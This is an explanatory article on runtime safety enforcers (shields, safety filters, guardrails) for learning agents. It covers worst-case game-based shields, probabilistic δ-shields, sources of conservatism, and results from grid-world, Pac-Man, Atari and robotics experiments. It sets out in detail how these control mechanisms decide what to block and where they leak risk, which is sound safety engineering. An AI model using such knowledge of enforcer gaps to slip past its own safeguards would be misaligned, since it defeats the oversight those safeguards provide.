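# How conservative should runtime safety enforcers be for learning agents?

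## What is a runtime safety enforcer, and what makes one conservative?

A runtime safety enforcer checks each action an automated agent proposes, before the action takes effect, and blocks, replaces or adjusts any action that fails the check. Engineers fit enforcers to robots, cars and aircraft, and software developers fit them to language-model agents that send email or move money. Because a separate and usually simpler component handles safety, the agent can pursue its task by whatever method works best, including a neural network that nobody can fully verify. But an enforcer may also stop actions that would have done no harm, and the more it does this, the more conservative it is.

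Several fields developed the idea more or less separately, and each has its own word for it. Computer scientists use "shield", usually for an enforcer that a program computes from a formal safety rule and a model with finitely many states. Control engineers use "safety filter" for enforcers that act on continuous systems such as vehicles. Aerospace engineers say "run time assurance", and people who build language-model systems say "guardrails". Similar terms can mean different things in different fields. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), supervisory control in robotics means switching to a verified safety controller, whereas a "supervisor" in work on language models is often just a second model that critiques the first.

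### The agent and its environment

Most of the theory concerns agents that learn by reinforcement learning. The agent observes the current state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward, along with the next state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to collect more reward.

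The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. It commonly also includes a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Take a delivery robot that comes to a junction which a forklift may enter. The state includes the robot's position and whatever its sensors report about the forklift. The robot has three actions, with these invented figures:

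| Action | Reward | Risk of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 10 | 1% |
| Wait, then cross | 9 | 0.1% |
| Detour | 6 | none |

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid the forklift. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and some will go badly. A designer can subtract reward for collisions, but the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cautions that even an agent making its best choices may pick an unsafe action. An enforcer therefore uses a safety rule separate from the reward. The rule defines the bad states, here a collision, and requires either that the agent never reach one or that the probability of reaching one during an episode stay within a risk limit.

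### Where the enforcer sits

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the enforcer as a function that takes the current state and the action the main controller requests, and outputs the action that reaches the machine. The output must keep the system safe and, subject to that, should stay as close as possible to the request. This description doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the requests can come from a neural network or a human pilot.

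*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides a runtime safety enforcer's function into a monitor that checks the proposed action, an intervention scheme that determines what happens if the check fails, and a fallback controller that can take over. The fallback matters even if it never runs, because many monitors approve an action only after confirming that the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards.

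An enforcer in this position corrects the action after the agent has chosen it, which the shielding literature calls post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the enforcer first gives the agent a list of acceptable actions, and the agent picks from it. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. For an algorithm without such a version, post-shielding is easier to add because the enforcer only has to overwrite the action.

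Overwriting can hurt learning, though. It may slow exploration, and the agent may credit a reward to the action it proposed when a different action earned it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the executed action. But Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that some algorithms are designed to learn only from actions their current policy produced, which excludes substituted actions.

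*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes how a designer can convert a pre-shield into a post-shield, or the reverse, without changing which behaviour is permitted. The pre-shield's list contains exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged, and the designer can turn such a list into a post-shield by specifying a safe substitute for every choice not on it.

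Krasowski and colleagues sort corrections into replacement, projection and masking. Replacement discards the agent's action and executes a verified one, either a random pick or a fixed failsafe such as braking. Projection substitutes the verified action nearest to the one the agent proposed. If a robot proposes moving at 3 metres per second and the check allows at most 2, it moves at 2. Masking is pre-shielding inside a learning algorithm. The enforcer sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy puts 50%, 30% and 20% on three actions and the first is unverified, masking changes the probabilities to 0%, 60% and 40%.

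The choice affects what the agent experiences. Projection concentrates experience at the edge of the permitted range, because every excessive request is moved there. It also needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are discrete. For example, it is not obvious what the nearest safe alternative to a particular email would be. With a fixed failsafe, the agent experiences the same action repeatedly. Masking preserves the agent's own way of exploring, but it requires knowing much of the acceptable set at every step. Replacement requires only checking one proposed action and keeping one safe action in reserve. It performed best on average in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmarks.

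### False interventions and missed violations

An enforcer can err by blocking or changing an action that the safety rule would have accepted (a false intervention), or by letting through an action that breaks the rule (a missed violation). Hobbs and colleagues call these false alarms and missed detections, and identify them with Type I and Type II errors in statistics. How many of each error a designer should tolerate depends on the machine. A lift door must almost never fail to detect a person in its way, but a false alarm is only a minor inconvenience because there are nearly always stairs.

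*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines two ideals for gates on tool-using language-model agents, one for each type of error. A gate is sound if no sequence of proposals gets a violation past it, and transparent if it never alters a compliant sequence. Ray measures lost usefulness as the probability that the gate alters an action, given that the action is compliant.

The most common statistic, the intervention rate, lacks that condition. It is the share of all steps on which the enforcer acts, rightly or wrongly. Suppose an enforcer catches every unsafe proposal and wrongly stops 2% of the safe ones. An agent that makes unsafe proposals on 30% of steps will trigger it on 31.4% of steps (all of the 30%, plus 2% of the other 70%). An agent that makes unsafe proposals on 1% of steps will trigger it on about 3%. The same enforcer's rate differs about tenfold between the two agents, so a high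 intervention rate may mean only that the agent often makes unsafe proposals. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) accordingly treats a high rate as a sign of mismatch between shield and agent, without assigning the fault to either.

A low intervention rate can also mislead. An agent that loses reward at every intervention tends to learn to avoid the enforcer's boundary, so the rate falls even if the boundary is badly placed. Hobbs and colleagues therefore use activation counts to compare how conservative enforcers are only when each is paired with the same main controller.

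Permissiveness is how much acceptable behaviour an enforcer leaves untouched. It avoids the problem if it is defined over all possible agents, as Heck and colleagues do. They say a shield allows a policy if the policy runs exactly the same with the shield as without it, and they compare shields by the sets of policies they allow. One can also count refusals of safe actions directly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) does so using logged transitions labelled safe or unsafe, and reports the result separately from whether the robot's planner reached its goal.

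All these measures need a standard for what was acceptable, and there is more than one. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which studies a filter applied to a language model's text during generation, counts an intervention as unnecessary if the text would have turned out safe anyway. By that standard, nearly every refusal to let the delivery robot cross now is unnecessary, since 99 crossings in 100 end well. Under a rule with a risk limit, whether the refusal is right depends on whether the 1-in-100 risk exceeds the limit. The rule is the more useful standard for an enforcer, which has to act before the outcome is known.

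### Where the conservatism comes from

Even an enforcer that never misses a violation will usually refuse some safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues explain that, in a given state, the enforcer's check can usually verify only some of the safe actions as safe, so the enforcer refuses the rest. If the model covers everything relevant that the real system can do, the enforcer may refuse safe actions but will not allow unsafe ones. Ray treats a language-model judge that has to decide whether an email contains personal data as capable of both kinds of mistake.

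How much an enforcer refuses depends on what its designer assumes about the environment, how precisely the designer can compute the safe set, and any threshold or margin the designer adds. An example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car driving towards a wall, illustrates all three. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is unsafe even though it has not hit anything yet. The safe set contains only the states from which the agent can avoid every bad state forever, which here means the states from which the car can stop in time. With braking deceleration *b* and distance *d*, the car can stop from any speed up to √(2*bd*). Hobbs and colleagues set *b* to 1, so at a distance of 2 units the limit is a speed of 2. An ideal enforcer would intervene only when the car reaches the limit for its distance.

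**The environment.** Now suppose a tailwind can push the car towards the wall with an acceleration of up to 0.2. An enforcer that assumes the worst case guards against every response the model allows, however unlikely. It therefore assumes net braking of 0.8, and the speed limit drops to 1.79. If the wind rarely blows that hard, a probabilistic enforcer could allow a higher speed at a small risk.

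Hsu and colleagues define a robust requirement and a probabilistic one. The robust requirement is that the system stay out of failure for every sequence of disturbances within the assumed bounds, and the probabilistic requirement is that it do so with probability at least 1 − δ. The two are equivalent when δ is zero, provided the probability distribution covers everything within the bounds. They find the probabilistic version suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are warier of it for self-driving cars, where the rare events that matter most can drop out of the statistics. However, a shield that assumes the worst case can be useless. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shield that assumes sensors always fail, when they only fail sometimes.

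This source of conservatism differs from the others because it changes the rule itself. Heck and colleagues note that a classical worst-case shield never blocks an agent that already satisfies the never-fail rule. The shield may block most actions other agents propose without making any false interventions by that rule. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk will find the same shield far too strict, but better computation won't resolve this because they disagree with the rule.

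Some conservatism comes from the limits of computation. Hsu and colleagues show that, in theory, a perfect safety filter would override only actions that immediately take the system out of the largest possible safe set, and an agent behind it could still reach the best performance that safety permits. But the general numerical method for finding that set needs exponentially more computation with each added state variable, and is practical only up to about six. Designers therefore settle for a smaller set that they can compute. For example, the set of states in which a robot stands still, touching nothing, is easy to find and safe in a static environment, but a robot confined to it is useless. In the car's case, suppose the enforcer checks only whether a gentle stop at half braking would succeed. Even with no wind, the limit falls from 2 to 1.41, so the enforcer refuses safe speeds between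 the two.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the check can matter. In its simulation, a robot must travel along a corridor that a faster obstacle repeatedly sweeps, and its fallback is to hide in a side pocket. Three filters used the same main controller and the same fallback. Two, Backup CBF and model predictive shielding, test whether a retreat would work immediately or after one 0.1-second step. The third, gatekeeper, also considers continuing for up to ten seconds before retreating. Averaged over five trials, the main controller kept control on 28.8% of steps under Backup CBF, 55.3% under model predictive shielding and 87.5% under gatekeeper. The robot reached its goal only under gatekeeper. The corridor and the safety requirement were the same each time, so the extra retreats under the other two filters added no safety guarantee.

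Perception can also make a filter conservative. The filters in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* work on a compressed representation of what the robot sees. Where safe and unsafe situations look alike in that representation, a cautious filter has to treat both as unsafe. A separate encoder for safety information reduced this overlap, and with the filter that used it, the robot had fewer safe actions refused and reached more goals. These results come from one simulated environment.

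Most safety filters intervene all-or-nothing once a computed **safety margin** falls to a set minimum, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). If the designer of the car's enforcer adds a buffer of half a unit in front of the wall, the limit becomes 1.73, again with full braking and no wind. The corresponding setting in a probabilistic shield is the risk limit, and in the text filter of *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* it is a threshold on the estimated chance of a safe ending. Raising that threshold makes the output safer but causes more false interventions. A margin is the easiest of these things to change, since it is one number and needs no new model. It is also easy to set too high, because it may cover uncertainty that the designer has already included in the assumptions about the environment.

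The effects of the tailwind, the half-braking check and the buffer compound. With all three, the enforcer assumes net braking of 0.3 over a distance of 1.5 and limits the speed to 0.95, less than half the speed from which the car could stop on a calm day. Removing the buffer would raise the limit only to 1.10. Keeping the buffer and the worst-case wind but allowing for full braking in the check would raise it to 1.55.

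## How do worst-case shields decide what to block?

A worst-case shield has to block actions while there is still time to avoid the danger. To work out how early to block them, computer scientists treat control as a game. The agent picks actions, an imaginary opponent picks what the environment does next, and the opponent wins if the system ever reaches a bad state. The shield permits only actions after which the agent can still avoid every bad state, whatever the opponent does.

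*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took this method from earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs, and adapted it to learning agents. Its running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

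### From a rule to a game

The designer first turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads what happens at each step and stores only what the rule requires. For the tank, it stores how long the valve has held its current setting. If the valve switches too soon, the automaton moves to an error state.

Worst-case shielding works for any rule that a finite stretch of behaviour can break. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel" can't be broken this way, because however long the robot has taken, it might still deliver. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that such rules are harder to enforce, partly because a shield may step in too early.

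The shield also needs an abstract model of the environment, which lists the possible results of each action without their probabilities. The model must include everything the real environment can do that affects safety, and it may include behavior that never occurs in the real environment. It can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as how much energy the tank's heater uses.

The designer then combines the two into a game in which each state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. The tank's game has 602 states. If the real tank does something the model rules out, such as springing a leak, this counts as a win for the agent, so the shield guarantees nothing.

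Solving the game means finding its winning region, which is the safe set as computed from the model. The algorithm starts with every state that isn't bad and repeatedly removes those from which the opponent can force a loss. Write Next(*s*, *a*) for the set of states that the model allows after action *a* in state *s*. Then:

- *W*₀ = all states that are not bad
- *W*ₖ₊₁ = all states *s* in *W*ₖ that have at least one action *a* with Next(*s*, *a*) entirely inside *W*ₖ

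A state needs only one good action to stay in the set, but that action has to be good against every response. The set never grows and there are finitely many states, so eventually a round removes nothing. The set that remains, *W*, is called a fixed point because further rounds leave it unchanged. In each state of *W*, the shield permits:

- Allowed(*s*) = all actions *a* with Next(*s*, *a*) entirely inside *W*

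According to *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023), computing what to block takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the game. But the game itself may be enormous.

The resulting shield blocks opening the tank's valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. If the inflow is usually 1.5 litres per second and the outflow 0.5, opening the valve at 94 litres would usually leave the tank at 97, but the shield still blocks it.

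### The junction as a game

The delivery robot's junction can be modelled as a smaller game. "Wait, then cross" is a single choice, so a robot that picks it must cross after waiting, even though the forklift can enter at any time.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| At the junction | Cross now | Far side, collision |
| At the junction | Wait, then cross | Committed to crossing |
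| At the junction | Detour | Far side |
| Committed to crossing | Cross | Far side, collision |
| Far side | Stay | Far side |

*W*₀ contains every state except the collision. The first round removes "committed to crossing", because its only action might end in a collision. The junction stays because the detour leads only to the far side. The second round removes nothing, so *W* consists of the junction and the far side.

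At the junction, the shield blocks "cross now" because it might cause a collision. It also blocks "wait, then cross" because that leads to a state outside *W*, even though waiting itself harms nobody. Only the detour is left, so the best available reward falls from 10 to 6. Compared with waiting, the robot gives up 3 points to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk. It would give up the same 3 points to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, because the shield doesn't use probabilities.

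Small changes to the model can greatly change what the shield blocks. If the robot could turn back after waiting, the shield would permit the wait but still block the crossing. If there were no detour, the second round would remove the junction too, and the shield would have to stop the robot from driving up to it. If the removals reach the robot's starting state, no shield exists. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible.

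### Why the shield blocks no more than its model requires

The safety guarantee follows by induction. The agent starts in *W*, every state in *W* has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action keeps the agent in *W*. Because *W* contains no bad states, the agent never reaches one.

The shield also blocks only what it must to guarantee that the rule is never broken. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) explains that a strategy that can leave the winning region of a game is not a winning strategy. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a version of this for learning agents. For any action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the abstract model and everything observed so far, in which allowing the action would create a positive probability of breaking the rule, whatever the agent did afterwards. Any shield that guarantees the rule in every environment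 fitting the model must therefore block that action too.

This proof uses the modeled environment, which may differ from the real one. The real forklift may be parked with its battery out, but the proof still holds if the model allows the forklift to move. So if a worst-case shield blocks too much, the cause is either the model or the never-fail rule.

A shield can be both safe and fully permissive here partly because it can judge each action from the current state alone. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that this holds as long as observations arrive without delay. When the controller sees only part of the state, *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) runs the same fixed-point computation over what the controller remembers. But safety and permissiveness conflict once a rule tolerates some risk, because the total risk depends on every path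 the agent might take, and Heck and colleagues point out that a shield observes only one.

### The first experiments with learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings, and none took more than about two seconds to compute.

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall, colliding with a moving opponent or lingering on a bomb. Only the unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In a driving simulation where a car learned to circle a block, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing needlessly, but its score was about the same as without the shield. In the water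 tank, agents with and without shields all found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

How the shield corrected the agent also mattered. In the larger grid world, some agents submitted a ranked list of three actions instead of a single action, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only agents that submitted a list and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the shortest path, although the shield used the same definition of a safe action for all agents.

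These results show that a worst-case shield needn't reduce performance, but the tests were favourable to it. The models of the grid worlds were exact, and in the other settings the forbidden behaviour had little to do with scoring well. A robot that gets the most reward by crossing in front of forklifts would be a harder test.

### Possible but unlikely events

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a demonstration in which the best route is dangerous. A drone delivers a package among buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The shields limited the probability of a crash within 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. A limit of 0% makes the shield plan for the worst possible wind, at least for those 20 steps.

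Under the zero-risk shield, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building, the longest route, and earned a lower final reward. The other two shields let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With either of them, the drone learned faster and earned more than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped the zero-risk shield, because the gusts were real.

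### Moves the real environment would never make

A model can also give the opponent moves that are impossible in reality. Suppose the forklift is 20 metres away and can travel at most 2 metres per second, and the robot needs 5 seconds to cross. Crossing is safe because the forklift needs at least 10 seconds to arrive. But if the model records only whether the junction is currently clear, the opponent can make the forklift appear in the robot's path, so the shield blocks the crossing. Adding the forklift's distance and top speed to the model would fix this, but the model would need many more states.

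The edge of a model can produce the same effect. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that computes shields for simulated physical systems. In one example, a player must keep a ball bouncing. The tool needs limits on the ball's height and speed, but a fast ball can exceed them, so the tool must also classify the states outside those limits as safe or unsafe. One option is to sample some of these states and check whether any is unsafe. For the ball, one sampled state was 22 metres up and moving at 26 metres per second, yet marked as stopped. The tool therefore classed everything outside the limits as unsafe, and the shield forbade hitting the ball when it was moving fast. The shield permitted more when the user instead declared everything outside the limits safe.

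Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested worst-case shielding in MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent must reach a goal without being caught by a patroller that walks a fixed route. Their software models the patroller as an opponent trying to catch the agent. With the shield's risk limit set to zero, the agent still learned the task quickly and kept avoiding the patroller. Without the shield, the agent's reward stayed low and the patroller kept catching it throughout training. Results are averages of five runs.

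This is good evidence that a shield can assume the worst about another actor without hurting the agent's performance much, and can even improve it, since the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error how to stay away. But the experiment compared the shield only with having no shield. A shield that knew the patrol route might have allowed a shorter path, and we can't tell from this experiment how much shorter.

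The software can model other actors as opponents while still assigning probabilities to the agent's own slips. In a second grid world, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping towards lava on some tiles, Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1%. With either shield, the agent earned high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava, while the unshielded agent kept falling in. The software generates each model directly from the grid world, so the two always match. Nobody can guarantee such a match for a warehouse. The software also has to list every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

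### What a grid adds

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm can't list every state. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) divides the range of values into a grid of cells and plays the game on the cells. A cell starts out as safe only if every point in it is safe. An action counts as leading from one cell to another if it does so from even a single point. In effect, the opponent chooses where in the cell the system is, and chooses again at every step. Control engineers have another approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works from the equations of motion.

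With full braking and no wind, the car approaching the wall can stop from a speed of 2.41 when it is 2.9 units away. If one cell covers all distances from 2 to 3, the shield has to allow for a distance of 2, where the highest safe speed is only 2. This rounding adds up over many steps.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, give an extreme example. A point circles an obstacle at a constant distance and never touches it. On a square grid with cells one unit wide, the algorithm first marks the cells that overlap the obstacle. It then repeatedly marks any cell where at least one position leads into a marked cell, until it has marked every cell unsafe, so no shield exists on that grid. When they instead described each position by its angle and its distance from the centre, the algorithm marked only the cells that overlapped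 the obstacle.

The same study simulated a satellite that steers around several obstacles to collect rewards. With a square grid of 176,400 cells, the shield still blocked a large region around the central obstacle where flying straight ahead was safe. A grid based on angle and distance removed this unnecessary blocking with only 27,300 cells. The trained agent scored 0.786 under the square-grid shield, 1.123 with no shield and 1.499 under the angle-and-distance shield. I would not attribute the whole gain to removing unnecessary blocking, because each shield permitted some actions that the other blocked.

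A finer grid also reduces the excess, if the computer can handle the extra cells. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, a 20-by-20 grid left no safe cells, while a 30-by-30 grid produced a working shield. But each added variable multiplies the number of cells.

A shield also becomes more cautious when it overestimates which cells an action can reach. For the bouncing ball, the 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues compared a rigorous method, which may overestimate the reachable cells, with simulation from a few sample points in each cell, which may miss some. On the fine grid, the rigorous method took 41 hours and sampling took 19 minutes. On a coarser grid, the rigorous method could not establish that any safe strategy existed, while sampling still produced a shield. With four or more sample points per dimension, a million test episodes with randomly chosen actions produced no violations.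 With two, the shield on the coarser grid allowed one. Sampling therefore reduces false interventions but adds some risk of missed violations.

A voltage converter in the same study shows how much of the blocking can come from the grid. On the coarsest grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that passed every test. With three or four points, the algorithm found more of the possible transitions and declared the starting state unsafe. On a finer grid, two, three and four points all produced working shields.

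How much a given shield hurts performance also depends on whether the agent trains with it. In a car-following task, agents that trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for agents that received it only after training. Agents in the second group had learned behavior that the shield kept interrupting.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

A designer can avoid much of this computation by stopping early. After *k* rounds, *W*ₖ contains the states from which the agent can avoid every bad state for *k* more steps. A shield that uses *W*ₖ instead of *W* blocks less, but it can let the agent into a trap. At the junction, a shield that checks only the next step permits "wait, then cross" because waiting causes no collision, but one step later no action is safe.

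Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used a short lookahead because they had no complete model of the games, only an emulator that could run them forward. They wrote 42 safety rules for 31 games and found that every agent they tested broke 24 of the rules, while only four rules held for all of them. Before each move, their shield simulates possible sequences of actions and rules out any action that has no safe continuation within the lookahead. The emulator is deterministic once a game has started, so there is no opponent to consider. If the shield rules out every action, it lets the agent's original choice through.

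With this shield, all the agents obeyed the rules that need little foresight, such as not overheating a gun by firing it too much. The shield was less reliable for rules with slower consequences. In the full version of their study, Giacobbe and colleagues tested 43 rules, and one agent with a five-step shield still broke 26 of them in every run. In *Bowling*, a bad throw misses the pins hundreds of frames later. With 18 possible actions, five steps already allow about 1.9 million sequences, and each further step multiplies that by 18. The shield usually avoids checking most of these sequences by trying the agent's preferred actions first, but no shortcut makes it practical to look hundreds of steps ahead.

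Looking further ahead makes the Atari shield stricter, but in the corridor simulation by Kim and colleagues, the filter that looked furthest ahead intervened least. The two kinds of enforcer have opposite defaults. The Atari shield allows an action unless it finds that a violation is unavoidable within the bound, so a longer search can find more actions to block. The corridor filters block an action unless they find a safe retreat, which a longer search is more likely to find.

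## What do probabilistic shields permit, and what do they guarantee?

A probabilistic shield calculates how likely each action is to lead to a bad state and permits the action if that risk is small enough. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the δ-shield, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020). They argue that a rule against ever failing can restrict an agent so tightly that it learns little about its environment, and that in many environments no policy can satisfy it.

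### How a δ-shield rates an action

In their setting, an agent shares a space with others it can't control, such as ghosts in the arcade game Pac-Man or forklifts in a warehouse. Jansen and colleagues estimate how these others usually move, whereas a worst-case shield would treat them as opponents. They count each one's moves in small practice mazes and group the counts by the agent's rough position relative to it, such as near or far, north or south. If a ghost at a crossing turned left on 30 of the 40 occasions when the agent was near and to the north, the model gives that turn a probability of 75%. The counts depend only on relative position, so the same model also works in larger mazes.

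These probabilities and the floor plan together define an MDP that leaves out the rewards, which don't affect safety. For one Pac-Man maze, leaving them out reduces the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹².

A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from such a model, then assigns each action *a* a value, val(*a*). This is the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state after taking *a*, assuming that the agent makes the safest choice at every later step. If best(*s*) is the lowest value of any action in state *s*, the shield permits *a* when:

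- δ × val(*a*) ≤ best(*s*)

The designer sets δ between 0 and 1, and a higher δ makes the shield stricter. At δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, so if the safest action carries a 10% risk, the shield permits anything up to 20%. At δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The shield always permits the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

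### The junction again

For the delivery robot at its junction, the rule gives these results:

| Action | Lowest achievable risk | Detour open, any δ above 0 | Detour closed, δ = 0.5 | Detour closed, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 1% | Blocked | Blocked | Permitted |
| Wait, then cross | 0.1% | Blocked | Permitted | Permitted |
| Detour | None | Permitted | Unavailable | Unavailable |

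When the detour is open, the lowest available risk is zero. Any positive δ times 0.1% is above zero, so the δ-shield blocks as much as the worst-case shield does. When the detour is closed, the worst-case shield permits nothing at the junction, while the δ-shield permits waiting for any δ and crossing immediately if δ is at most 0.1.

Opening a safe route can therefore make a δ-shield block actions it used to permit, even though those actions are no riskier than before. The problem also arises outside toy examples. Every benchmark that Heck and colleagues used to compare shields had a zero-risk policy, and the δ-shield allowed no risky choices in any of them, whatever the value of δ.

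The rule also contains no risk limit for the episode. Suppose the robot will meet only one junction. If its risk limit is 2%, all three actions are acceptable, but the δ-shield blocks two of them when the detour is open. If the limit is 0.5% and the detour is closed, a shield with δ = 0.1 lets the robot cross at once, at twice the acceptable risk. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any δ and any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where the shield blocks acceptable actions and environments where it allows actions that are too risky.

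### Why small risks add up

An additive version of the rule avoids the problem with zero by permitting any action whose value is within a fixed amount of the best. With a threshold of 0.5% and the detour open, the robot may wait and then cross, but may not cross immediately. This seems a sensible compromise for one junction.

Suppose the route has 100 such junctions and the robot waits and crosses at each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The shield never blocks the robot, because each wait adds only 0.1%. If the risk at each junction were the full 0.5%, the chance would be about 39%.

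The multiplicative rule has the same weakness. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end of its route and two earlier choices where it can take an additional 10% risk. Taking either additional risk raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. A shield with δ = 0.5 accepts any risk up to 20%, so it permits both, but an agent that takes both has a 27.1% chance of failing.

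This happens because val(*a*) is calculated on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step onwards. This assumption is applied again at every step, even when the agent has just taken another risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can therefore lead to a violation with high probability. They consider rating each action on the assumption that the agent will make the worst choices afterwards, and blocking any action whose value exceeds a fixed limit, but such a shield may leave the agent with no permitted action. At the first of the 100 junctions, even the detour would have a value of about 63%, because the robot is assumed to cross at once at the other 99.

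In Heck and colleagues' experiments, the additive shield permitted too much in one benchmark and too little in another. In the first, a device must serve requests before its battery runs out, and an agent that ignored safety failed with a probability of 47.9%. The shield permitted everything this agent did at risk limits of 1%, 5% and 20%, because no single choice raised the best achievable risk enough to be blocked. In the second, a slippery corridor with a pit, the same kind of shield permitted only 2% of another agent's choices at limits of 5% and 10%, exactly as many as the worst-case shield.

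Limits on single steps can keep the whole episode within its limit if they add up to no more than that limit, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. *RECREG* (2026) uses this to prove a guarantee for a shield that switches between the agent's policy and a safe backup policy. The difficulty is deciding how to divide the episode's limit among the steps. Dividing 0.5% equally among 100 junctions gives each one 0.005%, which is too little for even one wait. The designer could instead allow 0.1% at five junctions and nothing at the rest, but would have to know in advance where waiting is most useful.

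### The Pac-Man and warehouse experiments

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on agents learning to play Pac-Man. An agent gained 10 points for each dot it ate and lost 1 point per step. Clearing the maze earned 500 points, and being caught by a ghost cost 500. The figures cover 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
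|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 |

With four ghosts, the shielded agent never won, but it survived long enough to earn far more from eating dots than it lost for being caught.

In the warehouse, a forklift had to collect packages and deliver them to a crowded exit without hitting other forklifts. Jansen and colleagues shielded only its decisions at the crossings nearest the exit. The success rate rose from 0.16 with no shield to 0.31 with two shielded crossings and 0.71 with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference, so a shield can be useful without covering the whole warehouse.

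These are large improvements, but the learning agents were very simple. The Pac-Man agent considered only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away, so a shield that could look ten steps ahead could help it a lot. The experiments also compare the δ-shield only with no shield, so they are good evidence that it helps a weak learner, but they don't show whether using probabilities gave better results than a worst-case shield would have. In the larger mazes, a worst-case shield might have found no safe starting position, or it might have done just as well.

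Jansen and colleagues also had the shield lower δ to permit more actions when the agent stopped making progress, and restore it once progress resumed. This prevents an overcautious shield from halting the task, but the accepted risk then depends on the agent's progress.

### Shields that look only a few steps ahead

The Pac-Man shield covered only the next ten steps. With no time limit, the probability of being caught is often 1 whatever the agent does, which would make all actions look equally bad. Longer predictions also accumulate more error from the learned model and require more computation. Even with ten steps, preparing the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single processor.

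This limit explains the failures with three and four ghosts. A ghost more than ten steps away adds nothing to the calculated risk, so the shield permits moves that let several ghosts close in from different directions. By the time the ghosts are within ten steps, every move may be risky, and the shield can only permit the least risky one.

Another shortcut may have made this worse. To save computation, Jansen and colleagues calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. This can understate the danger, because the best escape from one ghost may lead towards another.

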